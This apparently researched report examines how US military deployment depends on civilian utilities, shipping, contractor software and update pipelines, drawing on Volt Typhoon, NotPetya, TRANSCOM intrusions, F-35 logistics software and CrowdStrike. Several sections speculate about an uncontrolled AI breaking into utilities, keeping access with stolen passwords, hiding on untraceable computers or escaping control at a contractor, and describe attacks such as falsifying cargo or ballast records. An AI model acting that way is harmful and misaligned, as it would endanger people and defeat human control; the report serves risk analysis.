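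Frank Lujan, the Guam government's chief technology officer, said in Marianas Variety's *Tech chief on cyberthreat* that in 2024 his office knew Volt Typhoon had affected parts of the island but had found no sign of it. Hackers who use stolen passwords and the victim's own programs leave few traces, so the group could have been there undetected. But without evidence of their own, people in Guam have had to take much of the claim on trust. It is also unclear whether the group had anything to do with the cyberattack on Docomo Pacific that caused an internet outage in March 2023, according to Marianas Variety's *Chinese malware could disrupt military operations on Guam*.

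Typhoon Mawar reached Guam on the day of Microsoft's announcement and left 98 per cent of the island without power, including Andersen Air Force Base. Crews needed nearly two months to restore power everywhere. The grid is fragile even in normal times, and Congress has noted weekly outages at the Navy's submarine piers. The bases already have outages, but a state that hacked the grid could time one for the week it moved against Taiwan.

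### Whether the hackers are still inside

US officials have not given a consistent account of how much access remains. Security Boulevard's *China's Salt Typhoon Attacks Guam entity; US Sanctions Chinese Company* (2025) reports that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, had described an attack on Guam's infrastructure, together with disruption of communications with Asia, as one likely scenario. Bruce's *Volt Typhoon's long shadow*, a commentary for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, cites a later US claim that Volt Typhoon has been "largely contained and eradicated" from the networks it entered. But officials have warned that any count of the victims is probably too low, and they can hardly remove hackers from networks they have not identified.

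In May 2026 CISA launched a programme called CI Fortify. According to The Washington Times (2026), CISA states on the programme's web page that Chinese hackers have placed malicious software and access points that they could use to "disrupt and destroy" American operational technology. The programme assumes that some attacks will succeed, and asks utilities to prepare to disconnect their vital systems, run them without the internet, telephone networks or outside suppliers, and quickly recover any system that an attacker takes over. A utility that could do all this would also be much better able to deal with an AI system that had broken in, because the remedy is the same for any intruder.

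### Spying or preparation for war

Bruce gives three reasons to think the hackers wanted to disrupt services. Most of the networks had little intelligence value. The hackers looked for network diagrams and equipment manuals. And Guam's ports and air bases would be critical to any American response to an invasion or blockade of Taiwan.

The targets' low value suggests that the hackers were preparing for a conflict, but they could have found some of the targets by chance. Tim Haugh, who led the National Security Agency until April 2025, told CBS News that Littleton offered China neither economic gain nor foreign intelligence, so the access could only be useful in a crisis or conflict. But Haugh also thinks China probably scans millions of American devices a day. Hackers who search that widely for out-of-date firewalls will find many small utilities, because small utilities are slow to update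 them. The hackers' later behavior is better evidence, because they kept their access to places with few secrets, in some cases for years.

The diagrams and manuals are the strongest of the three. A foreign intelligence service might want plans of advanced American equipment, but the layout of a small town's grid is useful mainly to someone who wants to operate or break the grid.

Guam would be important in a war over Taiwan, so the hackers may have been preparing to disrupt US military operations there. They may also have been spying, since companies that serve a large garrison may hold information worth stealing. Researchers at the security company Secureworks said the same group had been collecting military intelligence from US companies for at least two years, according to The Record's *Chinese hackers behind Guam breach have been spying on US military*. The hackers could have been doing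 both, because the same stolen password can be used for spying and for preparing a disruption.

China denies the accusations about Volt Typhoon. In May 2023 its foreign ministry called the United States a "hacker empire" and accused it of spreading false stories, according to GZERO Media's *Did China try to hack Guam?* China has since published reports disputing the accusations, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *China's Expanding Cyber Playbook*. These denials carry little weight because, as GZERO Media points out, China has never admitted to breaking into US networks. Outside government, Microsoft and Secureworks have also traced the group to the Chinese state.

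Preparation for disruption is therefore the most likely explanation, but it is less certain that military bases were the main target. Haugh suggested that attacks on places like Littleton could distract the United States at home and make it harder to mobilise. Senator Mike Rounds, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity, thinks China wants to deter the United States from fighting at all by threatening its main industries. Neither plan requires a base to lose power. Morales Torres sees a more direct military purpose and connects the intrusions to a Chinese doctrine called systems confrontation, which aims to paralyse the communications, energy and supply that let an army function. His explanation fits Guam well, though Haugh's is a better fit for Littleton.

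Morales Torres goes too far when he writes that Salt Typhoon, like Volt Typhoon, was not espionage. In Salt Typhoon, another Chinese campaign, hackers entered at least nine US telecommunications companies and read messages and call records. One of his own sources for it is a government advisory with "Global Espionage System" in its title. *Typhoons in Cyberspace*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, accepts that China has begun to prepare disruptive attacks but calls the two campaigns "profoundly different".

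### What an uncontrolled AI would share with a state

Volt Typhoon suggests that a capable state thought it worth years of effort to get inside the civilian services a military needs. The case does not show whether the plan would work. No outage at a US base has been publicly attributed to the group, and there is no evidence from the case on whether a base's generators and fuel would outlast an attack. Microsoft saw people typing commands, then adjusting and repeating them, so this was not a case of AI loss of control.

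An uncontrolled AI could use much of the same access, because an out-of-date firewall or a flat network is open to any intruder with enough skill. Whether today's models have that skill has to be determined by testing.

An AI could use stolen passwords to stay inside a utility's network, as the hackers did, and a utility that took nine months and a call from the FBI to discover the hackers might be no quicker to notice an AI. But an AI also needs computers to run on. If its operators found and shut down all of them, the attack would probably stop even if the utility had not yet changed its passwords. An AI running on computers that nobody could find would be much harder to stop.

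A state and an uncontrolled AI would differ most in purpose. A state can choose the utilities that serve important bases and wait for a war. An AI with no interest in Taiwan would have no particular reason to choose Guam, or to act in the week when an outage there would do the most harm. Most of the outages it caused would probably come in peacetime, when a base can usually cope with losing a few days. But a state also has reasons to hold back. It may fear retaliation, and it will probably lose its access once it has used it. It can also call off an attack as part of a ceasefire. An uncontrolled AI might have none of these reasons to wait or to stop.

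A state could also use an AI system to maintain its access to foreign utilities and then lose control of the system. That AI would start with stolen passwords, grid diagrams and instructions written for a war, so it would already have a military purpose. If one of the state's armed forces ran it, it would be a military AI. A failure at a civilian utility might still strand the brigade, but the loss of control would have begun in the attacker's own forces. This would support the view that military deployment is the most dangerous place to lose control of AI.

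## Commercial shipping and the 2017 attack on Maersk

Even with full power at its base, the brigade could not reach Poland without civilian carriers. US Transportation Command (TRANSCOM) moves American forces around the world. Its head, General Randall Reed, told the Senate that more than 85 per cent of US combat power is in the continental United States (*Statement of General Randall Reed*, 2026). Ships deliver 90 to 95 per cent of military cargo in wartime, according to Jason Ileto, a US Navy supply officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Aircraft are faster but can carry only a small part of that load.

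### From the loading yard to a foreign port

The brigade's equipment passes through five stages, each of which needs working computers.

| Stage | Who usually owns it | Computers it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Loading yard at the base | The Army, with power from a utility | Load plan and vehicle records |
| Railway to the port | Private railways own the track, and the Army supplies the heaviest railcars | Signalling and train control |
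| US port | A port authority or terminal company | Gate, storage-yard and crane systems |
| Ship | The US government or a shipping line | Booking, navigation, engine and stability systems |
| Foreign port and onward railway | Foreign companies and public bodies | Customs, terminal and signalling systems |

Ammunition is an exception, because much of it leaves through military terminals. TRANSCOM has ordered a 6.25-megawatt backup power plant for the terminal at Concord, California, so ammunition could still move there in a blackout that stopped the cranes at a commercial port. The military also owns the heavy railcars that carry tanks, but Reed warned that the whole fleet must be retired by 2035.

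Civilian companies have a larger role in carrying the military's logistics data than in providing its railcars. The Senate Armed Services Committee's 2014 report, *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors*, cites an estimate by TRANSCOM's commander that unclassified systems handled over 90 per cent of the transactions involved in deploying and supplying forces. Private companies own many of the networks that carry these transactions.

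Since the equipment goes through the stages in order, the slowest stage determines how quickly it moves. RAND's *Approaches to Strategic Sealift Readiness* found that the military requires its ships to be ready sooner than the rest of the delivery system can reasonably support. If the trains are three days late, a ship that is two days late does not delay the brigade any further.

### Contracts for commercial ships

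The Pentagon secures commercial ships through two linked arrangements. Under one of them, the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement (VISA), shipping companies promise to provide ships and related facilities in an emergency in return for preference for military cargo in peacetime. TRANSCOM can activate the agreement in three stages, with the defence secretary's approval.

Under the Maritime Security Program, the government also pays the owners of up to 60 commercial ships to keep them under the US flag, trading internationally and available to the military. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *§53106 Payments*, it pays $6.5 million per ship in fiscal 2026 and $6,675,500 in fiscal 2027. Sixty payments at the 2027 rate come to $400.5 million, the sum the head of the US Maritime Administration requested from Congress in *Statement of Captain Stephen M. Carmel* (2026). The subsidised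 ships provide most of VISA's capacity.

Reed said that in a war VISA would supply nearly 20 per cent of the capacity for moving forces and their dry cargo overseas, but over 95 per cent of the ocean capacity for keeping them supplied with dry goods afterwards. The brigade's tanks would therefore probably cross the Atlantic in a government ship, while its food and spare parts followed in commercial containers. The first premise, that forces need the civilian service, is much stronger for the supplies than for the tanks, although both still need the railways and ports.

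The contracts also depend on having enough peacetime trade. Carmel told Congress that the subsidy programme relies on the government payment, commercial cargo and the government cargo that US law reserves for American ships. The reserved cargo is declining, which he said was making the programme unstable. Without the subsidy, he expects owners to register their ships in other countries.

The pool of American ships is already small. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) counts 188 active commercial ships of over 1,000 gross tons in January 2025, or 0.55 per cent of the world fleet by carrying capacity. Only about 80 American vessels trade internationally, according to draft findings submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026).

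### The government's own ships

Until commercial ships are available, the military relies on the Ready Reserve Force, a fleet that the Maritime Administration keeps in port. Each ship must be ready to sail within five or ten days. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Navy Efforts to Recapitalize Surge Sealift Vessels* (2025) reports that the fleet has 48 ships, with an average age of over 40 years. Parts are hard to find, and some of the original manufacturers no longer service their equipment.

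In September 2019 TRANSCOM ordered 33 of the 61 ships in the government's fleet to sea without notice, in the largest such test it had run. According to The Maritime Executive's *Activation Exercise Reveals Challenges Facing U.S. Sealift Fleet* (2019), 27 of the 33 were ready within five days, just above the 80 per cent target. But six of those had faults that would have delayed a mission, so only 21 of the 33 (64 per cent) were ready without such faults. Some of the other ships in the fleet had been unavailable from the start. Inside Defense reported that TRANSCOM rated only 39 of the 61 (64 per cent) as ready for tasking.

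If all the ships rated as ready had performed like those in the exercise, the fully usable share of the fleet would have been 0.64 × 0.64, or about 41 per cent. That agrees with Defense News' *The US military ran the largest stress test of its sealift fleet* (2019), which reported that less than half the fleet would be fully prepared to sail in a crisis.

The current readiness figure is not public, and the Inspector General blacked out the readiness data in the 2025 evaluation. TRANSCOM held another activation during the COVID-19 pandemic but had not published the results when gCaptain's *Turbo Activation Ready Set Sealift* appeared. In February, the Heritage Foundation (2026) called a repeat of the large 2019 test "long overdue". Carmel said in June that it had been many years since anyone examined the whole transport system, including ports, as the Nifty Nugget exercise did in 1978.

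The fleet has also changed too much for the 2019 results to be a reliable guide. Fourteen ships retired in fiscal 2025 and 2026, and TRANSCOM replaced their capacity with ships that the Army had used to store equipment overseas. Reed called this relief short-lived, because 11 more ships will retire between 2027 and 2031. Under a 2018 plan, the Navy was to extend the lives of 31 ships, buy about 26 used ones and build new ones. By February 2025 it had extended the lives of six and bought seven, but had not started building any.

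Crews may be scarcer than ships. The reserve and commercial ships draw on the same limited pool of civilian merchant sailors. Ann Phillips, then head of the Maritime Administration, told Congress she was "not confident" that all the reserve ships would have crews, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. May Not Have Enough Mariners Available to Mobilize Sealift Fleet*. Short exercises cannot show whether there are enough sailors, because they do not have to keep the ships crewed for months.

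The reserve fleet thus provides a buffer by carrying the first wave while the Pentagon gathers commercial ships. It is a poor substitute for those ships over a longer period because the military designed it mainly around roll-on/roll-off ships, which vehicles drive onto, while most later supplies travel in containers.

### NotPetya

The 2017 attack on the Danish group Maersk is the best evidence of how long a large shipping company can be out of action. Maersk handled about 18 per cent of the world's container trade that year and ran 76 ports, according to a Reuters report published by Fortune, *Global Shipping Giant Maersk Is Reeling From the Ransomware Fallout* (2017). It also owned many of the ships in the Maritime Security Program.

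The attack began when hackers broke into a server belonging to the maker of MeDoc, a Ukrainian tax and accounting program, and hid malware in an update. Someone at Maersk's office in Odesa, Ukraine, installed the update, and the malware spread from that computer across the company's network, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk*. The malware, known as NotPetya, looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but it destroyed data. The CIA blamed Russian military intelligence, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware*. Ukraine was the main target, and Maersk was one of many companies affected.

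The outbreak began on Tuesday 27 June. By Ileto's count, Maersk lost around 49,000 laptops, 1,000 applications and 3,500 of its 6,200 servers. Its telephones also stopped working. The company shut down further systems itself to stop the malware from spreading, so part of the outage was deliberate. For a short time, the shipping line could not take new electronic bookings.

Jones reports in *Cyber Threats to Commercial Maritime Order* that seventeen terminals were unusable for several days. Two days after the attack, terminals in the United States, India, Spain and the Netherlands were still struggling. One in South Florida was turning away deliveries and incoming containers. At Tacoma in Washington state, which ships groceries and building materials to Alaska, dockworkers kept unloading with paper records, but far more slowly. The head of another shipping company told Reuters that none of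 Maersk's customers knew where their containers were.

Søren Skou, Maersk's chief executive, told investors that its ships had sailed normally throughout, that the affected terminals had been unable to move cargo for up to two days, and that business had returned to normal after two weeks. At least one terminal, Pier 400 in Los Angeles, was shut for longer, from 27 June to 1 July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017).

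Maersk recovered so quickly partly because of luck. Large companies use a system called Active Directory to record every user and computer and what each may do. Without it, a rebuilt server cannot identify authorized users. Companies keep several copies, but malware that spreads through the network can destroy all the connected copies at once, which is a common-cause failure. One Maersk server was offline during the attack because of a power cut, and the company rebuilt its directory from the copy on that machine. Recovery might have taken much longer if the power had stayed on.

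Maersk's annual report put the loss at $250 million to $300 million, according to FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market*. Jones puts the total for all NotPetya victims at $10 billion. The damage to Maersk's business did not last. Skou said in a statement accompanying Maersk's *Annual Report 2017* (2018) that revenue had grown by 13 per cent over the year.

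No public source shows that the attack delayed any military cargo. Ileto knew that Maersk's ships served in the Maritime Security Program, but he discussed such a delay only as a possible result of a future attack. Some military shipments may have been late without any public record of it, because neither the Pentagon nor a carrier has much reason to announce a delay. The case is evidence of what an attack can do to a carrier, but any effect on a military force has to be inferred.

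How much a similar stoppage would delay the brigade depends on when it began. A reserve ship has at least five days to get ready before it sails to the loading berth. A four-day port closure that began on the morning of the order would end before the ship arrived, so it would not delay the brigade. If the closure began when the ship tied up, it would delay the brigade by the full four days.

Supplies have a different buffer, the stock the brigade takes with it. Suppose the brigade lands with 30 days of spare parts and expects the first container ship on day 10. A two-week stoppage would delay the ship until day 24, when the brigade would still have six days of parts left. If the ship were due on day 20, it would arrive on day 34, four days after the parts ran out. An outage like Maersk's would therefore satisfy the second premise only for a force with small stocks or a late first delivery.

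### Other carriers and work by hand

The large number of companies and ports in commercial shipping only partly protects it from a single failure. Jones reports that five companies account for 70 per cent of global shipping. But hundreds of ports and thousands of smaller businesses handle the cargo, many of them still exchanging forms by fax or memory stick, and he thinks this lack of central organisation can make the system more resilient. If a virus stopped one of the five companies, the Pentagon could move some cargo to the others, but it would have less choice than a commercial customer if it wanted US-flagged ships with American crews.

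Separate companies can also depend on the same supplier. DNV, a Norwegian company, sells software to ship operators around the world, and Jones cites a report that a ransomware attack on DNV affected 1,000 ships. Ports are connected to shipping lines, customs offices and equipment makers, and an intruder might get in through any of these connections, according to *Maritime Port Digitization and Systemic Cyber Risk*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. The commentary describes a hypothetical attack in which malware spreads through shipping software to 15 Asian ports and causes losses of about $110 billion. That scenario is an insurance exercise and provides little evidence of how likely such an attack is. The real cases have been smaller, such as the ransomware attack that halted operations at the port of Nagoya in Japan.

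Jones knows of no publicly reported case of a significant, deliberate state attack on a major shipping company, apart from NotPetya, the war in Ukraine and Houthi attacks on navigation in the Red Sea. He suggests that states may hold back because a container ship carries goods from many economies, possibly including the attacker's own, a reason for restraint that an uncontrolled AI might not share.

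The other reply, that Maersk's staff kept cargo moving by hand, is true, and FreightWaves quotes the company as saying that its shipping line recovered quickly. This is good evidence that people can do the work of a booking system for some days, but weaker evidence that they could run a terminal where computers drive the cranes, or supply an army that needs particular containers in a particular order. Tacoma's dockworkers kept working but were badly slowed, and delays at a port can make a ship miss its scheduled date.

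NotPetya also followed fixed instructions and did not look for another way in once Maersk had rebuilt a machine. Maersk's two-week recovery, like recovery from past power cuts, therefore met no resistance, and it could take longer to recover from an attacker that kept trying to get back in.

TRANSCOM may become less able to fall back on manual procedures. It is building a Joint Transportation Management System to combine its transport and financial records, with full service due by fiscal 2030. Reed said the team had identified ways to cut manual tasks by 95 per cent. That should save money and reduce typing errors, but if nobody practises the manual procedures, fewer people will be able to load a ship when the system is down.

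### Intrusions that TRANSCOM did not know about

Well before NotPetya, the Senate Armed Services Committee examined how much TRANSCOM knew about hackers in its contractors' networks. It found about 50 successful intrusions or other incidents between June 2012 and the end of May 2013. At least 20 were successful intrusions by skilled groups of the kind governments often back, and the committee's sources attributed all 20 to China. TRANSCOM knew of two of the 20, according to the committee's summary, or one, according to the introduction to the same report.

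The committee also questioned 11 contractors directly: six airlines, three shipping companies and two logistics firms. Eight knew of no intrusions, though they may just not have noticed any. The other three reported 32, including 11 by the more skilled groups. TRANSCOM had heard about only one of those 11 intrusions.

Since 2010 TRANSCOM's contracts had required companies to report certain intrusions. By August 2013 the clause applied to more than 80 companies, which together had filed two reports. It covered only networks that held military data at the time, so a shipping line did not have to report a break-in to its ordinary booking system, even though the Pentagon would need that system in a war. None of the companies that discussed the clause with the committee interpreted it as TRANSCOM did.

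Government agencies knew more about the hacks than the contractors told TRANSCOM, but seldom shared it with the command. The FBI often did not realise that a hacked company carried military cargo, because TRANSCOM did not give it a list of contractors until January 2014. That list had about 80 names and did not show which were critical. The same problem arose later with the utilities that Volt Typhoon hacked.

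In response, TRANSCOM said it would require its contractors to report any suspected breach, according to Defense One's *After hacks, Transcom to require contractors to report data breaches* (2014). Gillis's *Hackers enter systems of TRANSCOM contract carriers* reported that the committee also proposed a legal category of "operationally critical contractors" with stricter reporting duties. The counts are therefore too old to measure what TRANSCOM knows now, but they still show that intruders could be inside a carrier's network for a long time before the military found out.

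The hackers stole emails, passwords, flight details and source code, and in 2012 they got into several systems aboard a commercial ship under contract to TRANSCOM. The committee's summary lists no case of them changing a cargo record, but it quotes the Pentagon's view that stealing information takes much the same access and skill as attacking a network.

### False cargo records

False cargo records, unlike a stopped port, can go unnoticed until someone opens a container. If an intruder in a shipping line's database swaps the destinations of 40 containers of tank parts and 40 of tents, the booking system still works, the ship leaves on time and the tracking page shows every container where it should be. The receiving brigade's mechanics discover the swap when they find tents, and by then the parts may be in another country. The delay includes both the time before the discovery and the time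 needed to resend the parts.

Shipping companies would be unlikely to catch the error. According to Jones, they mostly do not know what is inside the containers they carry, apart from hazardous goods. Tanks are easier to check because a soldier can read the number on each one as it drives aboard. False records are therefore most dangerous for supplies, for which the military also depends most on commercial ships.

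Commanders can unknowingly rely on records that contain honest mistakes. In an earlier evaluation, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the Navy's Military Sealift Command had no procedure for checking whether captains' readiness reports matched inspection results. This made TRANSCOM's estimate of how many ships it could use unreliable, and the office warned that commanders might make wrong assumptions about when equipment would arrive.

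Wrong data can also capsize a ship. In 2019 the car carrier *Golden Ray* capsized while leaving a port in Georgia because an officer had entered incorrect figures into the ship's stability computer. Ileto suggests that a hacker could cause a similar accident on the reserve fleet's roll-on/roll-off ships by falsifying the readings for ballast, the water that keeps a ship upright. If the ship blocked the channel, every vessel behind it would have to wait. No hacker is known to have done this, and a crew that measured its tanks by hand would have a good chance of noticing the false readings.

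Someone has already falsified ships' positions. In June 2021 tracking signals showed a British and a Dutch warship sailing from Odesa towards Russia's naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both still at the dock. In 2019 the crew of an American container ship approaching Shanghai saw another vessel jump around their screen, then lost satellite positioning altogether. A visual check showed the other vessel had never left port. In both cases, visual evidence that the interference could not affect exposed the false position. Reed told Congress in 2026 that TRANSCOM, which had been adding secure data links to aircraft, was extending them to its ships so that crews could receive warnings and change course.

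An independent check could also expose false cargo records. If the base kept its own list of what it had packed in each container, and soldiers at the port checked a sample of containers against that list, they would probably find a large swap before the ship left. If 40 of 400 containers were wrong, opening 20 at random would find at least one of the 40 with a probability of about 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. Changing only the four containers that hold the brigade's scarcest parts would be much harder to detect. A sample of 20 would include at least one of those four only about 18 per cent of the time, so the soldiers would do better to open every container whose loss could stop the mission.

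## Weapons software that contractors run and update

The right parts do not help the brigade if a contractor's software lists its vehicles as unfit to use. Sustainment software tracks a weapon's parts, maintenance and data, and helps decide whether a crew may use it. The best-documented example is the software that supports the F-35, a fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps and for many allies. The American services alone have more than 800.

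### Before and after a flight

The F-35 uses software called the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) that ALIS had more than 65 applications, covering mission planning, maintenance, spare parts and training.

Before a flight, the pilot plans the mission in ALIS and loads the plan into the jet from a portable memory device called the "brick". The brick also stores data from the flight, including codes that describe the aircraft's condition. After landing, maintainers copy this data to the squadron's server. They then use rugged laptops to look up repair instructions and record their work.

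Each F-35 squadron's server sends its data to a national server, which passes them to a central computer unit that handles all F-35 data. Lockheed Martin owned that unit in 2020. The national server also distributes software and data to all of a country's squadrons. A fault near the top of this chain could therefore affect many bases at once.

Each squadron normally has its own server, so it can keep working for a time if the connection fails. In 2018 GAO recommended that the Pentagon test how the jet would operate without ALIS for extended periods, but by December 2019 the Pentagon still had not determined how long the aircraft could safely fly without it. Squadrons sometimes deploy without their server because each of its cases weighs about 200 pounds. They then depend on an internet connection, which may be slow or unavailable.

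The Pentagon is replacing ALIS with a cloud-based system, the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). Defense Daily's *ODIN Logistics Software for F-35 to Reach Field Next Year* described ODIN as government-owned, with the software due to reach squadrons from 2023. Lockheed Martin still does much of the work. It designed the new servers, which can run either system, according to Aerotech News' *F-35 completes initial deployment of new, improved logistics hardware* (2022). In February 2026 it also received a $47.6 million order that included the move from ALIS to ODIN, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35* (2026).

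It is hard to tell how far ODIN has replaced ALIS. In a 2026 update, GAO wrote that the Pentagon had renamed ALIS as ODIN, so the new name does not prove that squadrons have new software. *F-35 Lightning II*, the fiscal 2025 review by the Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, still described ALIS as the system in use. DOT&E's *DOTE assessment of post IOTE F-35 Block 4 operational testing* says that ODIN keeps the chain of squadron, national and central levels, so moving to the cloud will not by itself remove the dependence on the central level.

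### When the software grounds a healthy jet

Many F-35 parts have an electronic record that includes the part's remaining service life. Under the programme's rules, an aircraft may fly only if ALIS holds the record for every such part on it. If a record is missing or corrupt, ALIS signals that the jet should stay grounded, even when mechanics know they fitted the part correctly.

GAO heard about faulty or missing records for spare parts at all five American bases it visited. One base reported up to 400 such records a week. Another received 263 spare parts in one month, 213 of them without records.

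Squadron leaders can decide to fly anyway. At one base they commonly released jets with more than 20 bad records. One commander normally made his mechanics correct the data before a jet flew, but said that in wartime his squadron would fly without waiting. The software's assessment is therefore a warning that people can overrule, at least in American units.

Such warnings still reduced flying time. One base lost 9,262 hours in a year, or 9 per cent of possible flight hours, while it waited for the contractor to resolve problems related to ALIS. Two other bases attributed losses of 2 per cent and 0.5 per cent to the system. These figures exclude the occasions when commanders overruled ALIS. The losses were small compared with the fleet's other problems. In fiscal 2019 the average F-35 was unable to fly any of its missions about 40 per cent of the time, largely because of a shortage of spare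 parts. Australia's air force said it had not seen the problems that others blamed on ALIS, according to ADBR's *First F-35 ODIN logistics systems enter service*.

Staff at all five bases distrusted the data in ALIS, so they kept separate records, often in spreadsheets. One base spent an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year on this. The duplicate records are a burden in normal times, but they would help a squadron keep flying if ALIS stopped working.

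False alarms also lead people to ignore alarms, and some users worried that they would dismiss a real one. A corrupted record could do more harm by raising no alarm. If someone changed a worn part's record to show another 500 hours of life, ALIS would clear the jet and the commander would have no warning to overrule. To catch the error, the mechanics would have to notice that their own spreadsheet showed a different figure, or see the wear on the part.

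### Who manages the fleet

GAO's *F-35 Aircraft* (2023) found that the Pentagon relied heavily on Lockheed Martin to manage the F-35's maintenance and supply. The Pentagon had not decided which of these jobs the government should do, and it lacked much of the technical data needed to do them. In 2023 the average American F-35 could fly at least one of its missions about 55 per cent of the time. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that this figure had fallen to 44 per cent by fiscal 2025, and that jets could perform all their missions only 25 per cent of the time. Air Force officials blamed the latest decline on scarce parts, corrosion and new jets that arrived with unfinished software.

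Congress has ordered the Air Force and Navy to take over management of this work by 1 October 2027 from the F-35 Joint Program Office, the Pentagon body that runs the programme. The Pentagon will probably miss the deadline, because as of February 2025 it planned to transfer information technology, maintenance and technical data by the end of 2028, and to leave engineering with the office until the programme matured.

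Under the law, the services may soon manage the work while Lockheed Martin continues to do much of it. In October 2026 the company and the Pentagon announced a framework covering ten years of F-35 production and support, which still needs approval and money from Congress, according to Lockheed Martin's *New Framework Agreement for Multiyear F-35 Production and Sustainment* (2026).

The contractors also know more than the Pentagon about where F-35 parts are. The aircraft's users share a pool of about 26 million parts worth some $31 billion. In a November 2026 report summarised in The Vanguard USA's *GAO*, GAO found that the Pentagon owns the parts but does not keep complete records of them, and that its property system does not connect to those of the two main contractors. If false entries appeared in a contractor's records, the Pentagon would have no complete records of its own to check them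 against.

### Could someone switch off an ally's jets?

In early 2025, as relations between Washington and Europe worsened, some European commentators warned that the United States might have a "kill switch" for allied F-35s. The program's chief told senators that Europe will have almost 800 F-35s within a few years, fewer than 10 per cent of them American (Aydogan, 2026, *Pentagon aims for 80% F-35 readiness by 2030, program chief says*).

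The claim is true only if a command can reach the jet, something on board obeys it, and the owner cannot undo it. No public document shows a device that meets these conditions.

A command to disable a jet could plausibly reach it on the ground, because the central unit exchanges data with each squadron, and the squadron loads some of what it receives into the aircraft. It is much less clear that the command would work. ALIS can mark a jet as unfit to fly, but American squadrons fly jets marked this way, so the marking does not disable the aircraft. Hidden code might, and most foreign customers cannot rule that out because they do not have the program's human-readable source code. An ally could block such commands by disconnecting its squadrons before a dispute began, but it would lose its normal support.

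The F-35 program office said in March 2025 that there was no kill switch. Lockheed Martin said it gives customers the infrastructure and data they need to sustain their jets. Switzerland's defence ministry denied that anyone could block its aircraft remotely, and Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft. The company and the governments have reason to defend a purchase worth billions, and a government that has not seen all the code can vouch only for what it has been told. But those who claim there is a kill switch have produced no evidence of one.

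The United States could also use a slower method that needs no secret device, by withholding spare parts, software updates or mission data, the files that help the jet recognise threats. Osborn's *Pentagon Pursues Improved "Hack-Proof" F-35 Computing* describes how the F-35 compares what its sensors detect with a library of known threats. A jet with an old library would still fly, but it would get worse at identifying an enemy who had introduced new radars.

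Without new parts, how quickly a fleet declined would depend mainly on its stock of spares. If a shortage of parts grounded 5 per cent of the remaining working jets each month, an ally that started with 40 would have about 29 after six months and 22 after a year. At 15 per cent a month, it would have only about 15 after six months. Mechanics could slow the decline by taking parts from grounded jets. The real rates are not public, and even with full American support many F-35s already wait for parts.

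Withholding software updates would probably take longer to cause harm. The Pentagon delivered no new combat capability to its own F-35s in fiscal 2025, according to DOT&E, yet F-35s flew in the war with Iran the following year. Air Force officials said the jets maintained high readiness rates during intense combat, according to Military Times' *F-35 proved combat readiness during Middle East deployments, Air Force officials say* (2026). The officials gave no rate in that account and were promoting their own aircraft. Still, the war suggests that an F-35 can fight without a steady flow of new features. In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, went further, claiming that users could "jailbreak" the jet's software like a phone's, but he did not explain how.

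Late software can keep a new jet out of combat from the start. Lockheed Martin put some finished F-35s into storage because the software for their upgraded computers did not work well enough. The services later agreed to accept jets with some combat functions disabled. By the end of September 2025 the company had delivered 158 jets with the new computers, and none of those sent to the American services was ready for combat. Unlike an older jet that misses an update, these jets had no working version of the software to fall back on.

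An AI system that escaped control at a contractor could have similar effects if it stopped shipments or blocked access to data. If the fleet were well stocked, people would probably have weeks or months to restore the service before most jets were grounded. A squadron overseas with few spares and no server would have less time.

### How an update reaches a machine

Large suppliers usually issue software updates in the same way. A developer changes the source code, and a build system, which is an automated set of computers, turns it into a program that a machine can run. The supplier then signs the program with a secret digital key and puts it on a distribution server. The customer's machine checks the signature and installs the update.

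A digital signature on an update shows that the supplier approved the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the program is safe. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, hackers inserted malicious code while the company's build system was producing an update. SolarWinds then signed and distributed the update itself. The hackers behind NotPetya also relied on an update that customers trusted.

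A supplier can do great damage this way by mistake. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software, which detects intruders. The company's analysis found that the file's format required 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, it read memory it should not have. Because Falcon runs deep inside Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

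CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already affected 8.5 million machines. Many crashed before they could download a correction, so technicians had to restart them by hand and delete the file. Some organisations had chosen to run older versions of Falcon as a precaution, but this did not protect them because the setting applied only to the main program, not to the smaller files that defined what it looked for.

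The best-documented victims of the CrowdStrike failure were civilian, including airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. There is no public evidence that it stopped a military operation, but it did disrupt companies the military relies on. Delta Air Lines, which belongs to the reserve fleet of airliners the Pentagon can call up in a crisis, cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. A military could therefore keep CrowdStrike off all its own computers and still have troops stranded because an airline uses it.

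The CrowdStrike failure was an ordinary malfunction, but it shows that restoring machines can take much longer than finding the fault. It also shows the value of sending an update to a few machines first. The Air Force did something similar with ALIS in 2020, when it checked new versions at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada before releasing them to other units.

### AI coding tools and the tests that follow

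AI coding tools could enter this path wherever people now write or check software. A contractor's engineer might ask one to write a function, write its tests or review a colleague's change. If the same tool did all three, the same mistake could affect the code, the tests and the review, which would be another common-cause failure. DOT&E's review of the F-35 does not mention such tools, and there is no public figure for how much of the jet's code they write.

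The review describes the tests that any new code must pass. Contractor and government testers first fly development versions, and a separate team of military testers then judges whether the software works in realistic missions. Testing can take years. Lockheed Martin planned three versions of one recent release and needed at least 13. More than 45 months after its first test flight, the release had still not reached ordinary squadrons.

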